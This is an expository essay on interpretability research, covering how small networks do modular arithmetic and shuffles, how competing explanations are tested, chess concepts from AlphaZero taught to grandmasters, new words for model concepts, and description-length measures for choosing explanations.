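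In the new coordinates, only six of the 56 frequencies in the first table are large enough to matter, so a reader can follow about a dozen numbers per column instead of 113. This meets Hunt's criterion for a difference in understanding, because it changes what the reader needs to know. But it helps only readers who know that a cosine and a sine of the same frequency together describe a point moving around a circle. Other readers still have a list of unexplained numbers, though most are now close to zero.

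The reader must also choose suitable waves. When researchers applied the same transform to networks that multiply with a remainder, they found every frequency present and concluded that multiplication used a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the choice of coordinates. With a modulus of 7, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder of a power of 3:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
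|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of that power of 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

We can multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7 by adding their exponents, 2 and 3, and looking up the remainder for exponent 5, which is also 5. This is correct because 12 − 7 = 5. Multiplying with a table of logarithms works the same way, except that here the exponents return to 0 after 5. When the numbers are ordered by their exponents, the network's waves are as few and as clear as they are for addition.

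Both changes of coordinates are reversible, so a patient reader could make them from the weights alone. That favours the weaker claim, that presentation affects only how much effort understanding takes. But, as with the magic square in number scrabble, the reader has to think of the new arrangement first, and several researchers who knew Fourier analysis well did not think of this one. Information is lost only afterwards, when someone ignores the small waves and treats the large ones as the explanation.

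### Clock or pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that some networks use the dials differently. They used a modulus of 59, but 7 is again enough to illustrate the idea. In the "clock" algorithm described above, the network moves around the edge of the dial. In the "pizza" algorithm, it takes the midpoint between the two input positions, which lies inside the dial.

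Four pairs of numbers give the answer 2: 1 and 1, 5 and 4, 0 and 2, and 3 and 6. Their midpoints all lie on one straight line through the centre. Each of the other answers has its own line, so a network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. This is harder near the centre, where the lines meet. The two algorithms therefore give the right answer different scores on a single dial:

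| Inputs | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 and 4 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 3 and 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

The pizza scores are the clock scores multiplied by |cos(π(*a* − *b*)/7)|, where *a* and *b* are the inputs. The two explanations disagree about the computation, because the intermediate results and the expected mistakes differ. The clock algorithm also has to multiply coordinates of one input by coordinates of the other, while the pizza algorithm needs only sums and absolute values, which are easy to build from neurons that replace negative numbers with zero.

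Zhong and colleagues tested a network whose attention layer always mixed the inputs in the same proportions. When they isolated one dial, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the clock formula for 75%. The network got 33% of sums right with one dial and 91% with three, because pairs that fall near the centre of one dial fall elsewhere on another. Networks with ordinary attention seemed to use the clock formula. When they trained networks with different amounts of attention, they found a fairly sharp switch from one type to the other, with some possible hybrids. Only about a third of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in neat circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which nobody had explained.

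Two later papers, by overlapping teams, dispute that these are separate algorithms, for different reasons. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied the same clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. They grouped the neurons by frequency and looked at the sums each group receives before it replaces negative values with zero. These sums should trace the edge of a circle in a clock, but in both networks they filled a disc, as they should in a pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

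If so, the usual description of the "clock" network was wrong about one of its steps, and rewording it would not have corrected the error. But the question may still be open, because Zhong and colleagues had found that this network's scores depend much less on the distance between the inputs than the pizza network's do, and a shared disc does not by itself explain that difference.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares the networks to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The dials narrow down the answer similarly. In the table of scores for 5 + 4, the first dial gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, the second to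 2, 5 and 6, and the third to 0, 2 and 4. Only 2 gets a positive score from all three.

Described this way, clocks and pizzas are two implementations of one algorithm. The description predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs will grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found that it does. Their description leaves out one difference, which they do not deny: one network may multiply where another takes an average. Whether two networks have "the same algorithm" therefore depends on which steps have to match.

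*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a very different kind of network, a diffusion model (a type of image generator) that adds numbers shown as pictures.

### Combining shuffles

A similar dispute concerns networks that combine rearrangements of five cards, of which there are 120. Given two rearrangements, the network has to name the one that has the same effect as doing the first and then the second. As *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) explains, the test contains only new combinations of familiar rearrangements, so a network can pass it only by learning the rule for combining them. Turning a dial cannot represent this rule, because the order of two turns makes no difference, while the order of two rearrangements usually does.

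In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network uses representations in the mathematical sense. A representation assigns each shuffle a matrix (a square table of numbers) so that multiplying two shuffles' matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and gives the highest score to the shuffle whose matrix matches the product. For addition with a remainder, the matrices are rotations, so the explanation by Nanda and colleagues is a special case. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined, two representations accounted for 85% of the variation in the scores.

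Stander and colleagues repeated the set-up and reached another conclusion. They found that each neuron sorts the shuffles into groups called cosets, for example by where the card in position 1 ends up. Suppose a neuron is checking whether the combined shuffle moves a card from position 1 to position 5. That happens only if the first shuffle moves it to some position and the second moves the card in that same position to position 5. So the neuron adds two numbers:

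| Position in between | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the first shuffle moves card 1 there | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| If the second shuffle moves a card from there to position 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If the positions match, the numbers cancel. If the first shuffle moves the card to position 3 and the second takes its card from position 4, the sum is 0 + 2 = 2 and the neuron fires. The network can then rule out every shuffle that moves a card from position 1 to position 5. There are 25 such pairs of positions, and together they identify any shuffle.

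The two explanations partly describe the same thing. Both teams found that the neurons' values contain only a few representations, and Stander and colleagues proved that neurons which sort by suitable cosets will show this pattern. But the teams disagree about whether the network multiplies matrices. Chughtai and colleagues reported finding the matrix products in the neurons, while Stander and colleagues found them only in one simple representation, whose matrices are just the numbers 1 and −1.

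Stander and colleagues also tried an experiment that makes sense only on their account. If all that matters is whether the numbers a neuron adds cancel, the neuron loses information when it replaces a negative sum with zero, and removing the minus sign instead should help. In 128 networks, this change kept accuracy at 100% and reduced the remaining error to almost nothing, although nobody had trained the networks to work that way.

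Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts were right about single neurons but incomplete about how neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the neurons could multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues had not explained why the network uses one set of cancelling numbers rather than another that would work worse. Wu and colleagues propose that the matrices move a small set of points onto one another, as turning a tetrahedron moves its corners, and that each neuron compares a pair of points. A neuron fits this description if and only if it has both of the properties that the earlier teams noticed.

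Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' experiments on a network that they knew the coset account could not fit, and got results in the same direction. Such experiments can refute an explanation, but an explanation that passes them is less well supported than it seems.

### When several explanations pass every test

It is tempting to think that better tests would always leave one explanation standing. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this with networks small enough for them to try every candidate. One had two layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to compute it. For example, one can check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is:

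| Inputs | At least one | Both | Only the first | Only the second | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To test whether a network uses a particular method, researchers pick the neurons that supposedly hold an intermediate result, such as "both". They overwrite these neurons with the values they had for a different input and see whether the answer changes as the method predicts. A score of 1 means that it always does. Méloux and colleagues found four kinds of ambiguity:

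- Several different parts of the network reproduced its behaviour with zero error.
- Within one such part, there were several consistent ways to interpret the neurons.
- Two different algorithms both scored a perfect 1.
- A single algorithm scored 1 in several different places in the network.

More examples would not help us choose between these explanations, because the network has only four possible inputs. The explanations also can't be reconciled as accounts at different levels of detail, since Méloux and colleagues held the level of detail fixed. The clock and the pizza predict different scores for 3 and 6, whereas these explanations pass the same tests equally well.

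Larger networks may leave less room for such ambiguity because explanations can disagree on many more inputs, but they also have many more places to look for a match. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. But someone who learns one of the perfect explanations and believes it is how the network works has been given no reason to prefer it to the others.

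### Whether two networks share an explanation

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask the easier question of whether two networks have the same explanation, whatever it is. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

The method samples networks because nobody can check every possible one. It makes variants of a network by altering parts that do not matter for the task, which should leave the network's explanation unchanged. It then compares the original's internal values with those of a variant and those of a second network. If the original and the second network share an explanation, the variant should be the closer match only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. The score is 0.5 if the variant is closer three times out of four, and 0 if it is always closer.

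Sun and Toneva first tested the score on networks whose methods they already knew. They built networks by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They used six methods, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. Networks built on the same method scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score can also reflect partial similarity, such as between sorting upwards and sorting downwards.

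They then tested two families of older language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Other researchers had already found that the two families complete these sentences in different ways. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two of the Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected. The largest Pythia model matched a model with about a seventeenth as many weights, so researchers could study the small model and apply what they learn to the large one.

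The method requires knowing in advance which parts of a network do not matter for the task. For the language models, this knowledge came from earlier studies. Learning that two networks score 0.92 also does not, by itself, help someone who understands neither of them to understand either one.

### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure how much an explanation captures by using it to prove that a network is accurate. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Trying all 16.8 million inputs would prove how accurate such a network is without any understanding of it, but an explanation should make the proof shorter. These networks attend most to the largest number and copy it, and the order of the numbers hardly matters,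 so a proof that uses these facts can cover many inputs at once.

| Proof | Computer operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's main parts separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee gets weaker because the explanation is not exact. A proof must assume that everything the explanation leaves out combines in the worst possible way, even if it almost never does. Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof and found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and that more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees.

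Wu and colleagues applied this measure to 100 networks that combine shuffles. With their own explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. With the coset explanation, the guarantee was 0% for every network. They point out that this does not show the coset explanation is false, since a cleverer proof might have made better use of it. Their own explanation also gave no useful guarantee for about half the networks, many of which turned out not to fit the explanation.

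Proof length is a good measure of how much of a network an explanation covers, and it is much more reliable than a reader's feeling of having understood. But it counts a computer's operations, so it doesn't measure how much background knowledge a reader needs. A proof that uses waves is equally short whether or not the reader has heard of Fourier. Anyone who has handled a pack of cards can follow the coset explanation and use it to work out why a particular neuron fired. The explanation with the better guarantees requires some knowledge of representation theory, which most people other than mathematicians never learn.

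## Chess ideas taken from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

When readers don't know the mathematics an explanation requires, a writer can find a simpler explanation or teach them the mathematics. Redrawing a number game as a grid or turning percentages into counts adapts the description to the reader. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) took the other approach. They searched AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays chess better than any person, for ideas that human players lack, then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters.

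AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and its search procedure tries out continuations. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from the network's internal values. Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts that humans didn't already know, so they could not start from a list of what to look for.

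### Finding ideas that have no name

The researchers treated a concept as a list of weights, one for each value in a layer of the network. Multiplying a position's values by the weights and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. To find the weights, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rejected. The made-up example below uses three values per position, while the real layers have 16,384.

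| | Preferred line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| After one move | 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 |
| After two moves | 0.7, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.6 |

The weights 1, 0, 0 give the preferred line the higher score at both steps, 0.9 against 0.3 and 0.7 against 0.2. Neither of the other values does this alone. The method searches for weights that separate the lines at every step, and favours lists with mostly zero weights. For a plan that works by preventing something, the preferred line has to score lower instead.

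Schut and colleagues looked for advanced ideas in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. They then filtered the candidates in two ways.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn each concept. The researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. The concept passed only if the network improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

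The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from the network's activity during AlphaZero's own games than from its activity during human games. This eliminated 27% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. The filter detects ideas missing from human games, but a grandmaster may know such an idea and consider it too risky to play.

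One surviving concept shows what the grandmasters had to learn. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn from h7 to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The result is the grandmaster's position with one black pawn a square further forward. But the pawn's advance exposes Black's king, and a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is 9 points for 6 by the usual count. White is better after this trade, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

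In another position that illustrates the same concept, White prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using immediate threats to gain long-term advantages, but they admit that this may not fully capture it.

### What the grandmasters learned

All four players had held a world championship title of some kind. Each studied three or four concepts, with a different set for each player, in three stages:

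1. The player looked for the best move in four positions per concept.
2. The player saw the same positions again with the continuations that AlphaZero had calculated.
3. The player looked for the best move in four new positions per concept.

Nobody told the players what the concepts were, or which positions belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
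|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The last total is probably a misprint for 16, because the reported gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 out of 16. Together the players went from 13 correct answers to 24. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two.

Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, and it can't support much more. Only the first player's gain, taken alone, is larger than chance would often produce. That player also had the lowest starting score, and so the most room to improve by luck. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, since eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain may still be real, but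 the evidence is weaker than it appears.

The study also had no control group. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player might look harder for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it less likely with players who always search for unusual ideas. They had addressed the same problem in the test on networks by training some on random positions, and a second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions too. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a chess-teaching experiment with stricter controls, in which some learners received useful explanations of the recommended moves, some empty ones and some none.

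Finding the right move in a new position is a good sign of understanding. The evidence would be stronger if the players could also predict when the idea fails, for example that the queen sacrifice loses with the pawn on h7. The study did not score this, but the players' comments suggest that they appreciated some of the plans. One player explained how a quiet queen move prepared the later pawn sacrifice, and called the sacrifice "not natural".

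Broader evidence that people can learn from superhuman programs comes from Go. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human players improved after AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, introduced unconventional strategies. But players can copy a strong move without knowing why it is strong, so better play alone does not show how much they understood.

### Why the study needed experts

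Schut and colleagues chose champions because they expected the new ideas to lie just beyond what these players already knew. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky had argued that learners can master things in this range with help but not alone.

In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon let a master, a good amateur and a beginner look at a chess position for five seconds and then asked them to rebuild it. With positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. With pieces scattered at random, the master did no better than the other two, though later experiments found that masters keep a small advantage even then. So the master did not have a better memory for pieces in general. Chase and Simon concluded that masters remember familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, while a beginner has to remember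 each piece separately.

Some chess programs depend on familiar positions too. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a network that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but falls close to amateur level at Chess960, a variant in which the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order.

A beginner shown AlphaZero's solutions would see the same pieces and moves as the grandmasters. The beginner could memorise that the bishop goes to g5 in the first position, but in the next position the important pieces are different, and nothing on the board marks them out. To see what the two positions have in common, a player must know that a small pawn move can weaken a king, recognise that AlphaZero's move is not the usual one, and follow the consequences for several moves. Pupils who read about a baseball game without knowing the rules had a similar difficulty.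 Nobody has tried AlphaZero's concepts on beginners, and Schut and colleagues suggest that other learners might need something other than examples.

Expertise can also hinder players. The grandmaster who moved the bishop straight to e3 was following sound principles about developing pieces and controlling the centre. Schut and colleagues suspect that human players have fixed expectations about which ideas belong in which positions, and that AlphaZero combines ideas more freely. If so, the knowledge that the grandmasters needed to follow the solution also made it harder to find.

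### Explaining the ideas in ordinary words

The grandmasters learned only from examples. Several projects now try to explain a program's moves in English, which would help players who can't work out the idea themselves. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), for example, presents QUEEN, a language model that plays chess and explains its moves.

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tested whether such reasons also apply to other positions. They asked language models for features that are present after a good move and absent after a weaker one. Many answers were true but useless. In one position, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the examples, but it was also true of similar positions where the advantage had disappeared.

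To fix this, they had a model write short programs that each check a position for a feature, and kept the features that occur more often in winning positions than in losing ones. The model then explains a move by choosing from these features. They scored each feature on positions the model had not seen, including near misses like the one with the pawn. The average score of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 3% to 30%.

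Fifteen titled players compared the new explanations with ordinary ones and preferred the new ones 60% of the time. However, 50% is within the margin of error, and two players judging the same pair agreed only 63% of the time. Press and Golubev also say that their score does not measure whether an explanation matches the engine's reasoning.

Choosing the better explanation is easier than learning from it. In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie used the term "ultra-strong" only for machine learning that can teach people what it has found. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) applies his standard to scientific discoveries and proposes testing whether scientists taught by an AI can solve problems they could not solve before. By that standard, the small AlphaZero study is a better test than the larger comparison of explanations, because its players had to find moves in new positions.

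### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide up the world differently and need new words to communicate. A word such as "fork", for a chess move that attacks two pieces at once, saves players from describing the pattern every time. A new word also avoids a false sense of familiarity. Calling something in a network "sentiment" because it resembles the human idea suggests that the two are the same. McDermott replaced HAPPINESS with G1073 for a similar reason.

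Hewitt and his co-authors demonstrated the idea with Gemma, a small language model from Google. They added a new word to its vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent this word. They trained one such word on pairs of answers so that using it in a request would make the model's answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, the ordinary model nearly always chose 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. With the new word in the request, its guesses varied much more.

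That example teaches a human concept to a machine. To teach a machine's concept to people, they trained a word to stand for the kind of answer Gemma rates as good. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When asked for the opposite, it refused to give a recipe. Gemma rated its "extremely good" answers 3.8 out of 5 on average and the opposite kind 3.2. A person can learn something from this about what Gemma rates highly, but only by reading the answers and working out what they share. The word makes it easier to request examples, but the grandmasters learned from examples without one.

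Hewitt and colleagues answer four objections:

- **Machine concepts will become more like ours as models improve.** They reply that models which surpass people will probably have more concepts that people lack.
- **Existing words are enough, because one can always write a longer description.** They accept that this may be possible, but say that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine, whereas "house" gives us "houseboat" and "courthouse".
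- **A complete map of a network's parts would explain everything.** They reply that biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system and still don't understand the worm.
- **The most exact explanation is the best one.** They reply that nobody would explain a program atom by atom.

They concede a lot in their reply about longer descriptions. If a long description can always replace a new word, the word only saves effort, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. To support the stronger claim, they would need a concept that people could not grasp from any description in words they already know.

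A follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), gives the objection some support. The researchers asked Gemma to describe its new words in English, then used the descriptions in requests instead of the words. On average across seven simple concepts, such as flattery and brevity, the new words produced 92% of the intended change in behaviour and the descriptions produced 83%.

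But a description that works on a model may mean nothing to a person. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its replies from an average of 43 sentences to 16, and also shortened the replies of a different Google model, but an English speaker wouldn't guess that "lack" means "brief". So testing explanations on models can't replace testing them on people.

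### Whether some concepts are beyond everyone

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a concept alien if a machine relies on it but nobody can translate it into terms people understand. They conjecture that such concepts are rare or absent in networks that have learned general methods and not just memorised answers. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to how such a network behaves, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it.

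The principle allows people plenty of time, notes, tools and good explanations. It is modelled on the fact that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it has enough time and memory. Perhaps minds above some threshold can likewise understand each other's explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for this. They also restrict the principle to minds within some "explanatory complexity class", which they leave for others to define. Until someone does, a defender can answer any failure by saying that the machine belonged to a higher class.

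The principle would also be too easy to defend if repeating a network's arithmetic counted as understanding the network. It is interesting only if it means that people can find a description short enough to use to predict what the network will do in new cases. That version would be false if some important behaviour had no such description, as Lillicrap and Kording expect of networks that do complicated tasks.

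In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason for pessimism. An idealised network's internal states have more possible properties than there are finite descriptions, so most of these properties have no description. But a real network stores its values with limited precision and uses only a few of the possible properties. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether any of the properties a network uses are beyond human concepts. More usefully, they point out that researchers could find such a property, switch it on and off, and measure its effects without being able to say what it represents.

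Evidence against the principle might come from a concept that matters to a network's behaviour and that another network learns quickly from examples, but that experts repeatedly fail to learn despite ample time and several teaching methods. The AlphaZero study used concepts that met the first two conditions. Its players failed to improve on five of them, but they had limited time, and four puzzles before teaching and four after are far too few to show that a concept is unlearnable.

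Learners could also fail repeatedly because they lack background that people could acquire. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on future AI systems, argues that advanced concepts are more likely in physics and mathematics than in recognising dogs or tables. To show how hard such concepts might be to interpret, it imagines a modern physicist trying to explain electronics in the year 500. People then were capable of understanding electronics but lacked the necessary mathematics and physics, which took centuries to develop. Students now learn the essentials in a few years.

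Unlike the concepts taught to the grandmasters, a concept that no human could learn might depend on thousands of small considerations that have to be weighed together and that no shorter rule summarises. A person could check any one of them, or add them all up on paper and get the network's answer. But they would have to do the whole sum again for the next case, because working through the first would not help them predict the second.

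## Choosing a model to explain a machine learning system

A network that combines thousands of small factors may not follow any short rule, but people affected by its decisions still want to know the reasons for them. Suppose a bank uses such a network to score loan applications. A refused applicant could do nothing with the network's weights, so the bank offers an explanatory model, which is a simpler description of the system meant to help a reader understand it. This might be a list of points, a few yes-or-no questions or a diagram. The reader has to be able to use the model. The model also has to match what the network computes, and the degree to which it does is called its faithfulness.

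### Two definitions of interpretability

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define interpretability by a model's form. A model is interpretable to the extent that people can understand or approximate how it gets from its inputs to its output. They compare this to the model having a short description. Their definition does not depend on knowledge of the subject. Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant has its real value or equals 1, because the formula is the same.

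They use a separate word, explainability, for connecting a model to what scientists already know. For example, astronomers have simple formulas for how dark matter thins out around a galaxy. They know what each number in these formulas does, but not why the formulas have that shape.

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, define interpretability relative to a user. Their user has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way of judging how well each concept applies, and limited time and computing power. A model is interpretable to this user if it meets three conditions:

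- **The model and the user agree on what each concept means.** If the user judges one apple to be larger than another, so must the model.
- **The output depends only on those concepts.** If a model calls something an apple because it is small and round, changing the background of the picture must not change the answer.
- **The model combines concepts only in ways the user can follow.** A rule with a thousand conditions may be clear in every part, but nobody could use it.

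The two definitions can favour different explanations. Suppose the bank can describe its network about equally well with a one-line formula containing a logarithm or a twelve-row table that needs only addition. The formula is more interpretable if we judge by form, because it is simpler. But under Barbiero and colleagues' conditions, interpretability depends on the applicant, and only the table is interpretable to someone who has never learned about logarithms.

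The disagreement is partly about words, since Gambhir and colleagues would count some of the applicant's difficulty as a lack of explainability. But they also say that their ranking of models by interpretability is subjective, because the designer or user decides what is interpretable. So their definition depends on a reader too, who seems to be a physicist able to see at a glance what a power law does. That is reasonable for a model that physicists share with each other, but a bank that has to explain decisions to the public should use the definition that explicitly mentions the reader.

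The user-relative definition has its own difficulties. Somebody has to find out what is in the user's vocabulary, and a fixed vocabulary doesn't allow for teaching the user a new concept, as the AlphaZero researchers did with grandmasters. It is also hard to check whether a model and a user agree. An earlier paper, *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025), proposes translating the model's input into the user's terms, letting the user work out the answer, and checking whether it matches the model's translated output. To be certain, one would have to test every possible input, and a picture of only 100 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰.

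The two groups also disagree about whether a bank has to use an opaque network. Gambhir and colleagues think interpretability involves a fundamental trade-off, because a model simple enough to understand can represent fewer patterns. Barbiero and colleagues call the trade-off an artefact of design, and report language models that meet their conditions and perform as well as comparable opaque ones. If the same is true of loan scoring, the bank could replace its network with a model that needs no separate explanation.

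### Choosing the shortest explanation

One way to choose a model is by its simplicity, which might not depend on the reader. Simplicity is usually measured by description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity. The description length of something is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it in a given programming language. *Defining and Evaluating the Degrees of Abstraction in Explanations with Kolmogorov Complexity* (Lemeire and Buijsman, 2025) compares two strings of 1,000 bits. One has no pattern, so a program that produces it has to contain the whole string. The other is "0001" repeated 250 times, which a very short program can produce. For a rule that approves or refuses loans, the description length is the length of the shortest program that always gives the same answers as the rule. No general method can find the shortest program for everything, so in practice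 people compare the shortest ones they know.

Judging rules by length alone would favour short rules that are wrong. A related method, minimum description length, avoids this by also counting the bits needed to correct a rule's mistakes. Suppose the bank has decided 1,000 applications. Listing the decisions takes 1,000 bits, one for each. A rule that looks only at income might take 40 bits but get 80 decisions wrong. Ten bits are enough to pick out one application in 1,000, so the corrections take 800 bits and the total is 840. A rule that compares debt payments with income might take 120 bits and get 30 decisions wrong. Its total is 420 bits, so it is the better description of the bank's decisions under this method, even though the rule itself is longer.

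But these lengths depend on the language. If *K*ᵤ(*x*) and *K*ᵥ(*x*) are the description lengths of *x* in languages U and V, the invariance theorem limits how far they can differ:

*K*ᵤ(*x*) ≤ *K*ᵥ(*x*) + *c*

The constant *c* depends on the two languages but not on *x*, because a single translator written in U can run any program written in V. Putting this translator in front of the shortest V program for *x* gives a U program for *x*, so *c* need be no larger than the length of the translator. A similar constant limits the difference in the other direction.

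The theorem offers limited reassurance because the constant can be larger than the difference in length between two explanations. For example, two loan rules might be equally accurate. Rule A uses the ratio of debt payments to income, while rule B lists a payment limit for each of several income bands. Language V has a word for the ratio, but defining one in language U takes 100 bits.

| | Length in V | Length in U |
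|---|---|---|
| Rule A (ratio) | 120 bits | 220 bits |
| Rule B (income bands) | 180 bits | 180 bits |

Rule A is simpler by 60 bits in V, but rule B is simpler by 40 bits in U. The theorem allows this reversal because *c* is at least 100, which is more than the original gap of 60. A ranking is guaranteed to stay the same in another language only if the gap exceeds the sum of the constants for both directions. If each constant were 100, a gap of more than 200 bits would be enough.

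For very long descriptions, such as gigabytes of data, the constant hardly matters. But a translator between two real programming languages is usually much longer than an explanation someone can read in a minute. The theorem therefore gives no assurance in the cases where people most need to choose.

Lemeire and Buijsman's examples show how much depends on the available words. If a pigeon pecks at red things and yellow things, they think it would be a poor explanation to invent the word "redow" for both colours and say that the pigeon pecks at redow things. Yet if it pecks at bright red, bright orange and bright yellow, they prefer to say that it pecks at bright colours. Their reason is that one standard way of coding colours has a single number for brightness and none for redow. Their preference matches most people's intuitions, but the reason they give for it depends on that code. In a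 community where "redow" was the ordinary word for a warning colour, it would be as short as "red".

A reader's background knowledge works much like a language's vocabulary. A reader who knows what "payment-to-income ratio" means needs only rule A, while others also need the definition. Whether the definition is worth learning depends on how often the reader will use it. In the example, the definition adds 100 bits once and shortens each explanation by 60, so it reduces the total length from the second explanation on.

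Wilkenfeld argues in *Understanding as Compression* that understanding is a kind of compression. On this account, one person understands something better than another to the extent that the first can produce more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. Wilkenfeld describes a fellow student who memorised a long logical proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one trivial step. An experienced logician remembers only the strategy and the rules of the system, and can rebuild the rest.

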